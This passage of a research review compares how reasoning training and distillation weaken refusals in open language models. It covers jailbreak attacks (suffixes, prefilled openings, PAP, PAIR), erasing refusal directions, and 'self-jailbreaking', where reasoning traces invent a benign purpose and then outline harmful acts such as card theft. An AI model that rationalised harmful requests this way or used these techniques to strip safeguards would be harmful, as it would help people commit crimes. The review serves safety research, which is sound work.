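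Llama 3.3 and its student are the only true parent-student pair. The student's accuracy at identifying risky content was lower than its parent's (82.58% against 87.43%), but its rejection rate rose from 52.48% to 55.08%, its responsibility rate rose from 50.32% to 53.78%, and its harm rate halved from 6.91% to 3.46%. The student therefore did slightly better than its parent on risky questions in Chinese, although it gave two fifths fewer safe responses on the code-interpreter test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese during pretraining and that the Chinese text in DeepSeek's training samples made up for it.

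A general improvement in Chinese is a plausible explanation, but it cannot account for everything. The student's rejection rate rose from 72.18% to 81.20% on questions that violate what the benchmark calls values, such as requests for violent or pornographic material, but it fell from 25.89% to 19.80% on questions involving discrimination, where better Chinese should also have helped.

The other five students had parents with no safety training, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found no documented safety-specific training for the distilled models themselves. Yet these students refused 59% to 63% of the risky questions, close to the 59% to 64% for the Instruct models. They probably learned this from the general samples in DeepSeek's data. Nobody tested their actual parents, so some of the refusal behavior may come from pretraining. Even so, distillation seems able to add refusals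 to a model that never had safety training.

The students did worse than the Instruct models in some respects. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave no harmful responses and gave responsible guidance on 63.71% of the questions. The R1 student of the same size gave harmful responses to 1.30% of the questions and responsible guidance on 50.54%.

The repaired students did better than the Instruct models on all four averages. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the students on about 50,000 samples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning examples, and their scores on MATH-500, a mathematics test, fell by at most 3.1 points. The team also repaired R1, and across all seven models the rejection rate rose from 60.54% to 68.93%, a gain of 8.39 points, although the paper's introduction gives the gain as 18.39. The safety samples covered some of the same subjects as the benchmark, including discrimination and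 infringement of rights, so the gain may be smaller on other tests.

### Distilled models under attack

Li and colleagues found a much larger loss in the 70B Llama student when they added misleading text to the end of each harmful request. On AdvBench, the attack succeeded 7.9% of the time against the parent and 58.6% against the student, a 7.4-fold increase. The student's rate of safe responses was therefore 41.4%, or 45% of the parent's 92.1%. The student was unusually sensitive to this type of attack, which raised the average success rate across their 32 models by only 3 to 5 points.

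The exact size of the loss is uncertain for two reasons. First, Li and colleagues name the parent as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but DeepSeek names Llama 3.3. Meta tuned both as assistants, so the difference between versions is unlikely to explain a 51-point gap. Second, the scoring rule counts unsafe reasoning traces as well as unsafe answers, and only the student writes traces. This may matter more, because some of the 58.6% may be responses in which the student discussed the request in harmful detail and then refused.

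In the same paper, Li and colleagues provide a good counterexample by comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a later student that DeepSeek trained on reasoning from an updated R1. They tested both models with reasoning on, using SORRY-Bench's 9,236 prompts and two attacks, the one at the end of the prompt and another that supplies the opening words of the model's response.

| Attack and model | Unsafe trace | Unsafe answer | Either unsafe |
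|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt: Qwen3-8B | 8.15% | 12.55% | 16.07% |
| End of prompt: R1 student | 3.66% | 7.48% | 9.04% |
| Start of response: Qwen3-8B | 28.25% | 17.81% | 36.49% |
| Start of response: R1 student | 29.67% | 22.47% | 37.25% |

Under the first attack, the student gave about 8% more safe responses than Qwen3-8B, and with so many prompts the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Under the second attack, the two models scored about the same, at 36.49% and 37.25%, but the student's answers were unsafe more often. Both the trace and the answer were unsafe in 14.89% of the student's responses, compared with 9.57% of Qwen3-8B's. The two models began harmful reasoning about as often under this attack, but after an unsafe trace the student gave an unsafe answer 50% of the time, compared with 34% for Qwen3-8B.

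This is also less of a before-and-after comparison than it appears. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Qwen3-8B is itself a distilled model. Alibaba skipped RL for it and used the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B as its teacher, training it first on the teacher's text and then on its own text with the teacher's guidance. Li and colleagues list Qwen3-8B as the student's parent. If DeepSeek instead started from the untuned base version, as it did for five of its first six students, the table compares two distillations of the same base model from different teachers. The result would still count against the view that R1's reasoning always makes a model less safe than the available alternative, but it would not show that safety training had survived.

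Li and colleagues found that, among the earlier R1 students, distillation helped the 32B Qwen model resist attacks at the end of the prompt but made little difference to the 7B and 14B Qwen models. None of their parent models had safety training, so these results measure what distillation added. The researchers still conclude that simple distillation of reasoning systematically degrades safety, but their evidence supports this best for the 70B Llama.

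### Three generations of OpenThinker

The OpenThoughts project, which builds open datasets of reasoning traces, provides another before-and-after comparison. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has safety training, to make three generations of a model called OpenThinker. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports the share of HarmBench prompts that got a harmful response, as judged by GPT-4o, and the over-refusal rate on XSTest.

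| Model | Harmful responses | Share of safe responses kept | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.5% | – | 4.4% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 36.8% | 74% | 4.4% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 42.8% | 67% | 2.4% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 55.5% | 52% | 5.6% |

The project's researchers found a clear trade-off between reasoning ability and safety, with each generation reasoning better and giving more harmful responses. The data also changed between generations, so the table does not prove that better reasoning causes the loss of safety. A general shift towards compliance is an unlikely explanation, because over-refusal barely changed. OpenThinker3 refused slightly more harmless prompts than its parent while complying with far more harmful ones.

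The researchers counted a response as harmful only if GPT-4o gave it the maximum score of 5. A parent and a student could therefore refuse the same requests and still get different results, if the student's more detailed answers scored 5 where the parent's scored 4. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of difference in usefulness between Llama 3.3 and its student, so part of OpenThinker's apparent loss of refusals could be a gain in ability. A full test would report refusals and the quality of unsafe answers separately.

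In the same table, DeepSeek's own 7B student has a harmful-response rate of 30.5%. This is lower than any OpenThinker model's rate, even though DeepSeek's student was built from a mathematics model without safety training. Starting from a safety-trained parent evidently did not guarantee a safer student. DeepSeek's training data included general conversation as well as reasoning, which may explain the lower rate.

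### Another distillation method on the same models

If training on reasoning traces is what weakens refusal, a different distillation method might do less damage. In *aiXamine* (2026), Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute compared R1 distillation with iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the method used to train the Cogito models. The comparison used the same two starting models for both methods, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

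Their most striking result is on what they call adversarial robustness, measured with AdvGLUE and a related test. Both ask a model to do ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, after someone has subtly altered the text to mislead it, so the score doesn't measure refusal of harmful requests. It fell from 56.9 to 2.6 out of 100 on the same architecture after R1 distillation. IDA reduced it moderately for Llama and raised it for Qwen.

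The size of the fall is odd. These tasks offer two or three answers, so guessing would score between a third and a half. A model that scores 2.6 may be failing to answer in the required form, which a long reasoning trace could easily cause. Deliberately misleading text can push a score below chance, but seldom that far.

Deniz and colleagues also looked inside the models. They took 50 altered sentiment questions and recorded each model's last-layer hidden state at the end of the input. A hidden state is the list of numbers in which a model represents the text so far. They then measured how closely each distilled model's list $a$ pointed in the same direction as the original model's list $b$, using cosine similarity:

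$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means that the two are at right angles.

| Starting model | After R1 distillation | After IDA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.094 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.069 | 0.532 |

R1 distillation left almost no resemblance at that point in the network, while IDA preserved much of it. Deniz and colleagues attribute this difference to on-policy correction, in which the teacher also scores the student's own text. They argue that R1's students lacked this correction, copied the teacher's text too exactly and became overconfident, so small changes in the input could mislead them.

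The comparison is consistent with that account but cannot isolate it, because the two developers also used different data and training procedures. Similarity was also measured at the end of the input, where a model is preparing its first word of output. A model trained to begin with a reasoning trace will differ there from one that answers at once, even if both understood the question in the same way. Fifty questions about sentiment are also weak evidence of how a model represents a dangerous request. To link this evidence to lost refusals, researchers would have to repeat the measurement on harmful prompts, starting from a safety-trained parent, and check whether the students with the lowest similarity refused least.

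### An audit of SFT, RL and distillation

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison of training methods. They compared reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters against ordinary instruction-tuned models, and grouped the reasoning models by training method: SFT on reasoning traces, RL, and distillation. They judged only final answers, so the reasoning models did not have an extra chance to fail in their reasoning traces.

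Kini and colleagues tested refusals only for distillation. On HADES, a set of prompts about topics such as violence, fraud and self-harm, the safety score was 80% for the instruction-tuned models and 20% for the distilled ones. The share kept is therefore 25%, the lowest of any study here apart from the eight phishing conversations. But all four distilled models are R1 students whose actual parent models had no safety training, so the comparison measures how much less safe they are than the instruction-tuned models a developer might have chosen instead.

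The figure depends heavily on the test, even as a comparison between alternatives. In the OpenThoughts results, one of these students, DeepSeek's 7B model, gave 81% as many safe responses as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompts and scoring rules differ, and Kini and colleagues combined several models, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

The audit compares all three groups on toxicity, measured by asking models to continue about 1,200 provocative text fragments. This tests restraint more than refusal, but it is the closest the audit comes to comparing the methods on safety. Kini and colleagues compared each group with the average of all five instruction-tuned models, 17.7 out of 100, and found the largest rise after SFT. Their results for individual models allow a fairer comparison between each reasoning model and the instruction-tuned model of the same size and family.

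| Training | Average toxicity | Rise over the common baseline | Rise over matched baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41.9 | 24.2 | 18.0 |
| RL | 31.4 | 13.7 | 21.7 |
| Distillation | 20.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 |

With matched baselines, RL overtakes SFT, and distillation has almost no effect on average, although individual scores changed greatly in both directions. When the prompt encouraged toxic language, the 8B Llama student scored 50.06, compared with 8.08 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the 7B Qwen student scored 46.38, compared with 57.44 for its baseline.

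The audit's three labels, SFT, distillation and RL, also overlap. DeepSeek made its students by SFT on reasoning traces, so the SFT and distillation groups differ mainly in data and starting model. DeepScaleR-1.5B, one of the RL models, scored 23.59 for toxicity, and DeepSeek's 1.5B student scored 23.29. Their scores stayed within a point of each other when the prompt encouraged or forbade toxic language. The most likely reason is that DeepScaleR's developers applied RL to that student. If so, much of what the audit attributes to RL at that size comes from distillation.

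The audit may have counted some formatting failures as refusals. Models had to label everyday actions "wrong" or "not wrong", and the smallest SFT model was recorded as refusing every one of these harmless questions. After seeing five worked examples, it refused none, so it had probably failed to follow the format before. The 7B SFT model's refusal rate remained high even with examples, at 81%, so formatting may not explain every case.

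Finally, Kini and colleagues measured how far each kind of training had moved a 1.5B model from its instruction-tuned baseline. They used the KL divergence over whole responses, which splits into a part for the trace $z$ and a part for the answer $y$ that follows it:

$$D_{\text{response}} = D_{\text{trace}} + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[ D_{\text{answer}}(y \mid z) \big]$$

The divergence is summed over tokens, so it can be large for a long trace even when each step changes little. An average of 0.5 per token gives 350 over a 700-token response. The R1 student's total divergence was 357 on the toxicity prompts but 12 on questions about recent news, slightly less than the 13 between the instruction-tuned model and its base model. The SFT model's totals were higher on both, at 474 and 294.

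Kini and colleagues found that the models with the largest divergence tended to lose the most safety, and they propose divergence as a warning sign for developers. They did not measure it on HADES, where safety fell the most. Developers also cannot tell from a large divergence alone whether a model has stopped refusing or now explains its refusals at length.

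## Why does harmless reasoning training weaken refusals?

Reasoning datasets consist mostly of mathematics, code and science problems, and nothing in them encourages a model to help with a crime. Yet after training on such data, OpenThinker3 gave only about half as many safe responses as its parent model. Two possible explanations come from 2024 research on ordinary chat models. Refusals may depend on the first few words of a response, or on a single pattern in the model's internal state. A later explanation is specific to reasoning models, which may identify a request as harmful but then produce a justification for answering it and comply.

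### Opening words and the refusal direction

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how a response begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which has no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers made the base model's responses start with "I apologize, but I cannot", that figure fell to 2.1%, close to the chat model's 0%. When they started the chat model's responses with the opening of a harmful answer, it often continued the answer.

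If refusals depend on the opening tokens of a response, later training could remove the refusals by changing little beyond those tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on three harmless datasets, both normally and with a penalty for changing the model's token probabilities. The penalty was much stronger for the first five tokens.

| Fine-tuning data | ASR before | ASR after normal fine-tuning | ASR after protecting the opening |
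|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| Mathematics word problems | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

Protecting the opening prevented most of the damage, which supports their argument. But the mathematics problems, with their short worked solutions, raised the attack success rate by less than two points, and a Gemma model lost almost nothing on any of the three datasets. Something else must explain why long reasoning traces can do so much more damage.

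Later work confirms that ordinary safety training is shallow, but also shows that training can affect later parts of a response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between positions 20 and 100 of a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow stronger as it writes more of a harmful response, so the model still recognises harm after the first few words, when its tendency to refuse has faded.

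The other explanation from 2024 concerns the model's hidden states, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers can treat a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, so that moving a hidden state along the direction strengthens or weakens the concept. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one such direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. If refusal depends on a single direction, further training might weaken it by accident.

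Researchers have since found that refusal is more complicated than this. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for different kinds of refusal, although moving along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* repeated the erasure test on four reasoning models and found that erasure increased compliance less reliably than in chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%, so refusal seems harder to separate from other abilities in these models.

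Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model can therefore stop refusing a request even though it still represents the request as harmful.

### Self-jailbreaking

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that this often happens within the reasoning trace, without any trick by the user. One of their milder examples comes from s1.1-7B, which is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 science, mathematics and puzzle problems with reasoning traces. A user asks it to outline a strategy for stealing credit card information from a shop's customers. The trace restates the task, describes credit card theft as a serious crime and includes a reminder to be careful. It then suggests that the user may be a security professional testing defences, or someone from the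 shop who wants to protect it, though nothing in the request supports either idea. After this, the trace settles on a high-level plan. The invented purpose served as a reason to answer, but the answer explains how to commit the theft, not how to prevent it.

In other traces, the model treats the request as fictional, hypothetical or educational, suggests that answering might do some good, or speculates that the act is legal where the user lives. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) independently describes the same failure, in which a model recognises harmful intent but later overrides that judgement.

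Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on StrongREJECT's 313 original prompts, which contain no jailbreaks. The models they used as parents had attack success rates under 5%, while the reasoning versions had rates of 60% to 95%. For 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers, the trace before the answer contained at least one self-jailbreaking sentence. GPT-5 identified those sentences. On 250 traces that the researchers had labelled by hand, 93.9% of the traces GPT-5 flagged contained self-jailbreaking, and it flagged 93.0% of the traces that did.

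The ASRs are high partly because of the scoring rule. GPT-5 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and Yong and Bach counted everything above 1 as unsafe, including mostly unhelpful answers with one useful detail. The OpenThoughts researchers counted only answers that scored 5.

Three of the nine comparisons are also not true before-and-after tests. Two involve models distilled from R1 whose actual starting models had no safety training, and the third involves Nemotron, which NVIDIA built from another R1-distilled model. The three s1.1 models provide better evidence because all started from safety-trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models.

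Self-jailbreaking cannot explain the whole loss. The ASR of s1.1-7B was 80.2%. Even if 60% of its unsafe answers involved self-jailbreaking and all of these became refusals, the ASR would still be 80.2% × 0.4 ≈ 32%, far above the parent's. Yong and Bach stopped the models' reasoning after 500 tokens in the safety tests, compared with up to 8,000 in their tests of reasoning ability. With longer traces, the share of unsafe answers that involve self-jailbreaking might rise because the model has more room to rationalise, or fall because it has time to reconsider.

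Self-jailbreaking does not seem to come directly from the training examples. Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 data for common self-jailbreaking phrases, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none. The model may instead be applying a more general habit from good problem-solving traces, which often switch to another interpretation when the first one fails.

### Compliance and perceived harmfulness inside the model

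Yong and Bach looked for two directions in the model's hidden states to see how these sentences affect it. One represents compliance, the tendency to do what the user asks, and the other represents perceived harmfulness, the model's estimate of how dangerous the request is.

They extracted both from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the parent of s1.1-7B, because it followed their instructions more reliably. For compliance, they gave the parent 100 questions from XSTest under opposite instructions: always help, or always decline. They kept only the responses that obeyed the instruction and averaged the hidden states over the response tokens. At each layer $l$, one of the successive stages of processing in the network, the direction is the difference between the two averages:

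$$v_l = \bar{h}_l^{\,\text{helps}} - \bar{h}_l^{\,\text{declines}}$$

They found the perceived-harmfulness direction the same way, except that they asked the parent to classify each request and told it to label everything unsafe or everything safe.

They then measured how far a hidden state $h_l$ points along a direction by projecting it:

$$\text{score}_l = \frac{h_l \cdot v_l}{\|V\|}$$

Here $V$ joins the direction vectors from all layers into one long vector, and dividing by its length keeps the layers on a common scale. Suppose a model had one layer with two numbers in each hidden state, and its perceived-harmfulness direction was (3, 4), which has length 5. A hidden state of (2, 1) would score (2 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 2. If the next sentence of the trace changed the state to (1, 1), the score would fall to 1.4, and the model would be treating the request as less harmful.

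s1.1-7B was already much further along the compliance direction than its parent model at the end of the prompt, so part of the change occurs before the model starts reasoning.

The researchers then tracked the scores across a 26-sentence trace about building a website that promotes hatred. After writing that this is illegal in many places, the model suggested a mock site for educational purposes. It then wrote that the user might be curious or writing a story, and later that the user might be a student of extremism. Around these sentences, perceived harmfulness fell and compliance rose.

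One trace could be a coincidence, so Yong and Bach ran a controlled comparison on 102 hand-labelled cases. They stopped each trace at a self-jailbreaking sentence, had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer contained a rationalisation, and compared the effects of the two versions, keeping everything before the sentence the same.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
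|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten | −0.2 | +0.1 |

This is good evidence that the rationalisations change the model's internal state, but not that the change produces the harmful answer. To test that, the researchers added a small multiple of the perceived-harmfulness direction to the model's hidden states, starting immediately after a self-jailbreaking sentence. Without steering, about 90% of the answers gave at least an outline of how to carry out the request. The model refused more often as the multiple increased. Steering it away from compliance also increased refusals.

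Restoring perceived harmfulness can therefore bring refusals back, but this doesn't show that losing it caused the original failure. A strong enough push towards refusal may work whatever the cause. In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, such a push made chat models refuse even harmless requests.

The two directions seem to represent different things, because they are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. When Yong and Bach asked the model whether a harmful request could cause harm, steering it away from compliance made it decline to help, while steering it away from perceived harmfulness made it call the request safe.

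The perceived-harmfulness score is more reliable for measuring changes than absolute levels. When the researchers computed the direction from response tokens, the StrongREJECT prompts scored as safe before reasoning in both s1.1-7B and its parent. When they used prompt tokens, the same prompts scored as highly unsafe in both models. The score dropped at self-jailbreaking sentences with either method. This internal analysis also covers mainly one 7B model, and nobody has shown that the same directions explain the larger models' failures.

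### Fifty safety examples

Yong and Bach also retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the start, adding 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning problems. Each safety example contained a trace that recalled a usage policy and applied it to a request. They repeated the experiment with an 8B Llama 3 model.

| Model and test | Reasoning data only | With 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, StrongREJECT | 80.2% | 4.9% |
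| Qwen, WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama, StrongREJECT | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| Llama, WildJailbreak | 94.1% | 24.6% |

The Qwen model gave safe responses to direct requests more than 95% of the time, and its mathematics and science scores did not fall. It remained weaker on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts. Using all 1,000 safety examples would probably not have helped much, since a Llama model trained on the full set had attack success rates of 7.8% and 21.4%. The researchers did not report whether the new models refused more harmless requests.

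Since so few examples were enough, reasoning training had probably left intact most of what refusal requires. The examples did not stop the rationalising, however. About 37% of the new Qwen model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking in the trace, but its compliance score was lower than s1.1-7B's. A rationalisation therefore seems most dangerous in a model that already tends to comply. The new model also opened traces with phrases like "Okay, so", which means that a model can still refuse after losing the apologetic opening that Qi and colleagues described.

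### Have the models forgotten what is harmful?

Reasoning models still seem able to identify harmful requests, which suggests that reasoning training did not erase their knowledge of harm. Yong and Bach asked three kinds of reasoning model whether the StrongREJECT prompts were safe or unsafe, and they answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. However, every prompt was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. Yong and Bach also found that the model correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking traces. But their instructions to GPT-5 defined self-jailbreaking as rationalising a request that the model knows is harmful, so that figure is partly true by definition.

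Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, provide a better test because they included harmless requests. They fine-tuned the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 Instruct models on 10,000 reasoning examples. The rate of harmful responses rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input. After fine-tuning, a probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy in both models. But a second probe, which predicted whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

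Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it. Their second result could have another explanation. The fine-tuned models still avoided harmful responses about 80% and 75% of the time, so they may now make the decision later, in the reasoning trace, where a probe on earlier hidden states could not detect it. The models may also have lost some safety knowledge. The 3B model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge fell from 69.1% to 57.9%, though the 7B model's fell by only three points.

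Forgetting could also occur because reasoning and refusal use the same parts of the network, so that improving one disturbs the other. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified the neurons (individual units in the network) that were most active when a model refused. Switching these off raised the rate of harmful responses by 13.26 points on average and lowered mathematics accuracy by 18.19 points. Switching off the same number of random neurons slightly reduced harmful responses and lowered mathematics accuracy by only 7.32 points. Refusal and mathematics therefore seem to share neurons, although the selected neurons may simply be important for many tasks.

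Yan and colleagues also measured the interference directly. Let $a$ be the fall in neuron activity on harmful requests after training, and $b$ the rise on mathematics problems. Their measure is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{RAS} = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

This score is high only when both changes are large. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.4, the score is 0.4, but if they are 0.7 and 0.1, it is 0.175. Across four models, its average correlation with the rise in harmful responses was 0.65. For the KL divergence, which Kini and colleagues proposed as a warning sign, the average correlation was only 0.23, and it ranged from 0.89 in one model to −0.80 in another.

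### Compliance and missing safety data

A general increase in compliance would fit the internal measurements of s1.1-7B. It is unlikely to fully explain the weaker refusals of OpenThinker3, which has the same parent model, because OpenThinker3 did not become more likely to answer harmless requests.

The lack of safety data in the reasoning mix does not seem to fully explain why refusals weaken, although the success of the 50 examples might suggest that it does. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics questions that required only copying earlier text, with no reasoning, the rate of harmful responses fell by 0.05 points. With reasoning data, it rose by 5.27 points. If the absence of safety examples were enough to weaken refusals, the copying task should have weakened them too.

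The kind of reasoning also matters. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite a set of long traces in two versions, one with lazy habits, such as seeking confirmation of a first idea instead of checking it, and one without them. Across eight models, training on the lazy traces raised the rate of harmful responses by an average of 14.9 points, compared with 1.8 for the careful traces. Five of the eight models became safer after training on the careful traces, even though the training data included no safety examples. The two versions were similar in length, so length does not explain the difference.

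Zhu and colleagues also preserved refusals without adding safety examples to the training data. They estimated a direction that separated refusals from harmful answers in the parent model, then penalised movement along it during reasoning training. Harmful responses stayed at 10.0% in the 3B model and 11.3% in the 7B, no higher than in the parents. However, the penalty may have avoided the problem more than solved it in the 7B model, where it worked partly by making long reasoning less common.

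The most plausible account combines these explanations. Some reasoning data make a model more likely to attempt any task it receives, and training without safety examples does not correct this. The model still detects danger, but this has less influence on its answer.

### When the refusal disappears

Researchers disagree about where in the trace this influence is lost. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* places the loss at the very beginning for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The study took prompts that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, fixed the first sentence of the trace, and let the model write the rest 15 times. On a request about identity theft, the model refused every time when the trace began "someone is asking me how to", but complied almost fully when it began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might", with an average score of 0.98 out of 1.

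In the second opening, the model treats the request as its own problem to solve, much as it would in a mathematics trace. But another opening with "I'm trying to figure out" averaged only 0.18, so no simple rule links the wording to these averages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which learned to reason about safety policies, settled on refusal or compliance more gradually.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found that the failure occurs at the end of the trace. They used a probe to estimate, at every token, a model's intention to refuse. In poorly aligned models, including two R1 students, the estimate rose during the reasoning, stayed high, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. In safer models, it barely dropped. The researchers traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in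 the text. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the ASR below 10%.

However, the probe may have detected harmful subject matter rather than an intention to refuse, because Yin and colleagues trained it on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies to harmless ones. In that case, the high scores would show that the model still recognised the danger, as Yong and Bach also found, and would be consistent with the model deciding to comply in the first sentence. To tell whether a probe detects harmful content or an intention to refuse, researchers would need to train it on harmful requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

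Any general explanation must also account for models that reasoning training leaves safe. Zhu and colleagues looked for models that became less safe while keeping their reasoning ability, and found this only in the 3B and 7B Qwen models. The pattern did not appear in two runs with the 14B version, or in similarly small Gemma and Ministral models. Some of these runs did not fit the pattern because reasoning got worse, but Ministral did not become more harmful on the main test. The 14B model's size does not seem to have protected it, since Yong and Bach's s1.1-14B, from the same Qwen2.5 Instruct family, had an ASR of at least 60%. The two teams used different data, prompts and scoring rules, and we can't tell from their experiments which difference mattered.

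## Does a student model inherit its teacher's safe and unsafe habits?

Training on mathematics traces can weaken a student's refusals even though the traces never show how the teacher responds to harmful requests. Researchers have separately tested whether a student picks up its teacher's own habits, both safe and unsafe. Some tried to pass on safe behaviour by training a student to imitate another model's refusals. Others gave a teacher a bad habit, removed every visible sign of it from the teacher's output, and checked whether a student trained on that output still acquired it.

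### Imitating R1's safe responses

The most direct way to teach a student model safe behaviour is to fine-tune it on a teacher's safe responses to harmful requests. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, did this with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, had R1 respond, and kept only the responses that the ReasoningShield classifier labelled safe in both the reasoning trace and the answer. They then fine-tuned four reasoning models on 1,000 of these responses, plus 100 harmless questions to limit over-refusal.

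They then tested the models on 50 other harmful questions, asked plainly and through two automated attacks. PAP rewrites a request as a persuasive appeal, and PAIR uses another model to keep revising the prompt based on the target's replies. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after training.

| Model | Plain requests | PAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60% → 20% | 64% → 40% | 66% → 54% |
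| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46% → 10% | 52% → 40% | 82% → 58% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36% → 4% | 56% → 40% | 64% → 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% → 8% | 84% → 76% | 92% → 90% |

The three R1 students learned to refuse plain requests far more often, while Qwen3-14B already refused nearly all of them and gained almost nothing. All four models still failed often under attack. On the 7B model, the PAIR attack succeeded on 27 questions instead of 33, a difference that could be due to chance.

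To find out why, the researchers read R1's traces and identified five risky patterns.

| Pattern | What R1 does |
|---|---|
| Lack of safety awareness | Never identifies the request as harmful |
| Strong vacillation | Wavers over whether to fulfil the harmful request itself |
| Weak vacillation | Rejects the harmful request but wavers over its harmless-looking framing, such as a persona that the prompt asks for |
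| Harmful additions | Supplies dangerous details while discussing the request |
| Inconsistency | Gives an answer that contradicts the trace, for example by complying after deciding to refuse |

Filtering with ReasoningShield removed most examples of the other patterns, but it raised the proportion of weak vacillation from 33% to 66%. The classifier probably kept these traces because R1 does turn down the dangerous part. In a comparison of 250-sample training sets on the 7B model, removing the other four patterns made no improvement, while removing weak vacillation as well cut the ASR from 45% to 21%. A student trained on traces that take the persona seriously apparently learns to do the same in cases where it then complies.

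Discarding every risky sample would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the researchers changed the instructions they gave R1. They first used an existing prompt that told R1 to look out for illegal or unethical requests. Training the 7B model on the resulting responses lowered its average attack success rate over the three tests from 38.0% to 14.7%. Their own prompt also told R1 to refuse at once, without considering other ways to fulfil the request, and this lowered the rate to 6.7%. Averaged over the four models, the PAIR attack succeeded 76% of the time before this training, 63% after training on R1's ordinary safe responses, and 13% after training on the improved ones. R1 was the teacher in both cases, so the difference between 63% and 13% came from how it wrote the examples.

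The improved examples raised the over-refusal rate from 0.8% to 6.7% in the 7B model and from 2.7% to 10.7% in Qwen3-14B, and lowered the Llama student's average score on mathematics and coding from 47.2% to 41.9%. Without the 100 harmless questions, ASRs on the 7B model fell to 2% or less, but over-refusal reached as much as 54.7%.

Short traces written by GPT-4o were enough to lower the 7B student's average ASR to 7.3%. But when the researchers instead paired every harmful request with an empty trace and a stock apology, the ASR stayed at 63.3%, the same as before training. The same data lowered Qwen3-14B's ASR to 1.3%, but the model's coding score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%.

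### Imitating o1-mini's refusals

In the R1 experiments, imitation made most students somewhat safer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, found that it can also make them less safe. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and used its responses to fine-tune three models that already had safety training. The students saw o1-mini's answers but not its reasoning. They were then tested on MultiJail, a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, on which o1-mini itself gave unsafe responses only 3.1% of the time.

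| Student | Before | Trained on all responses | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

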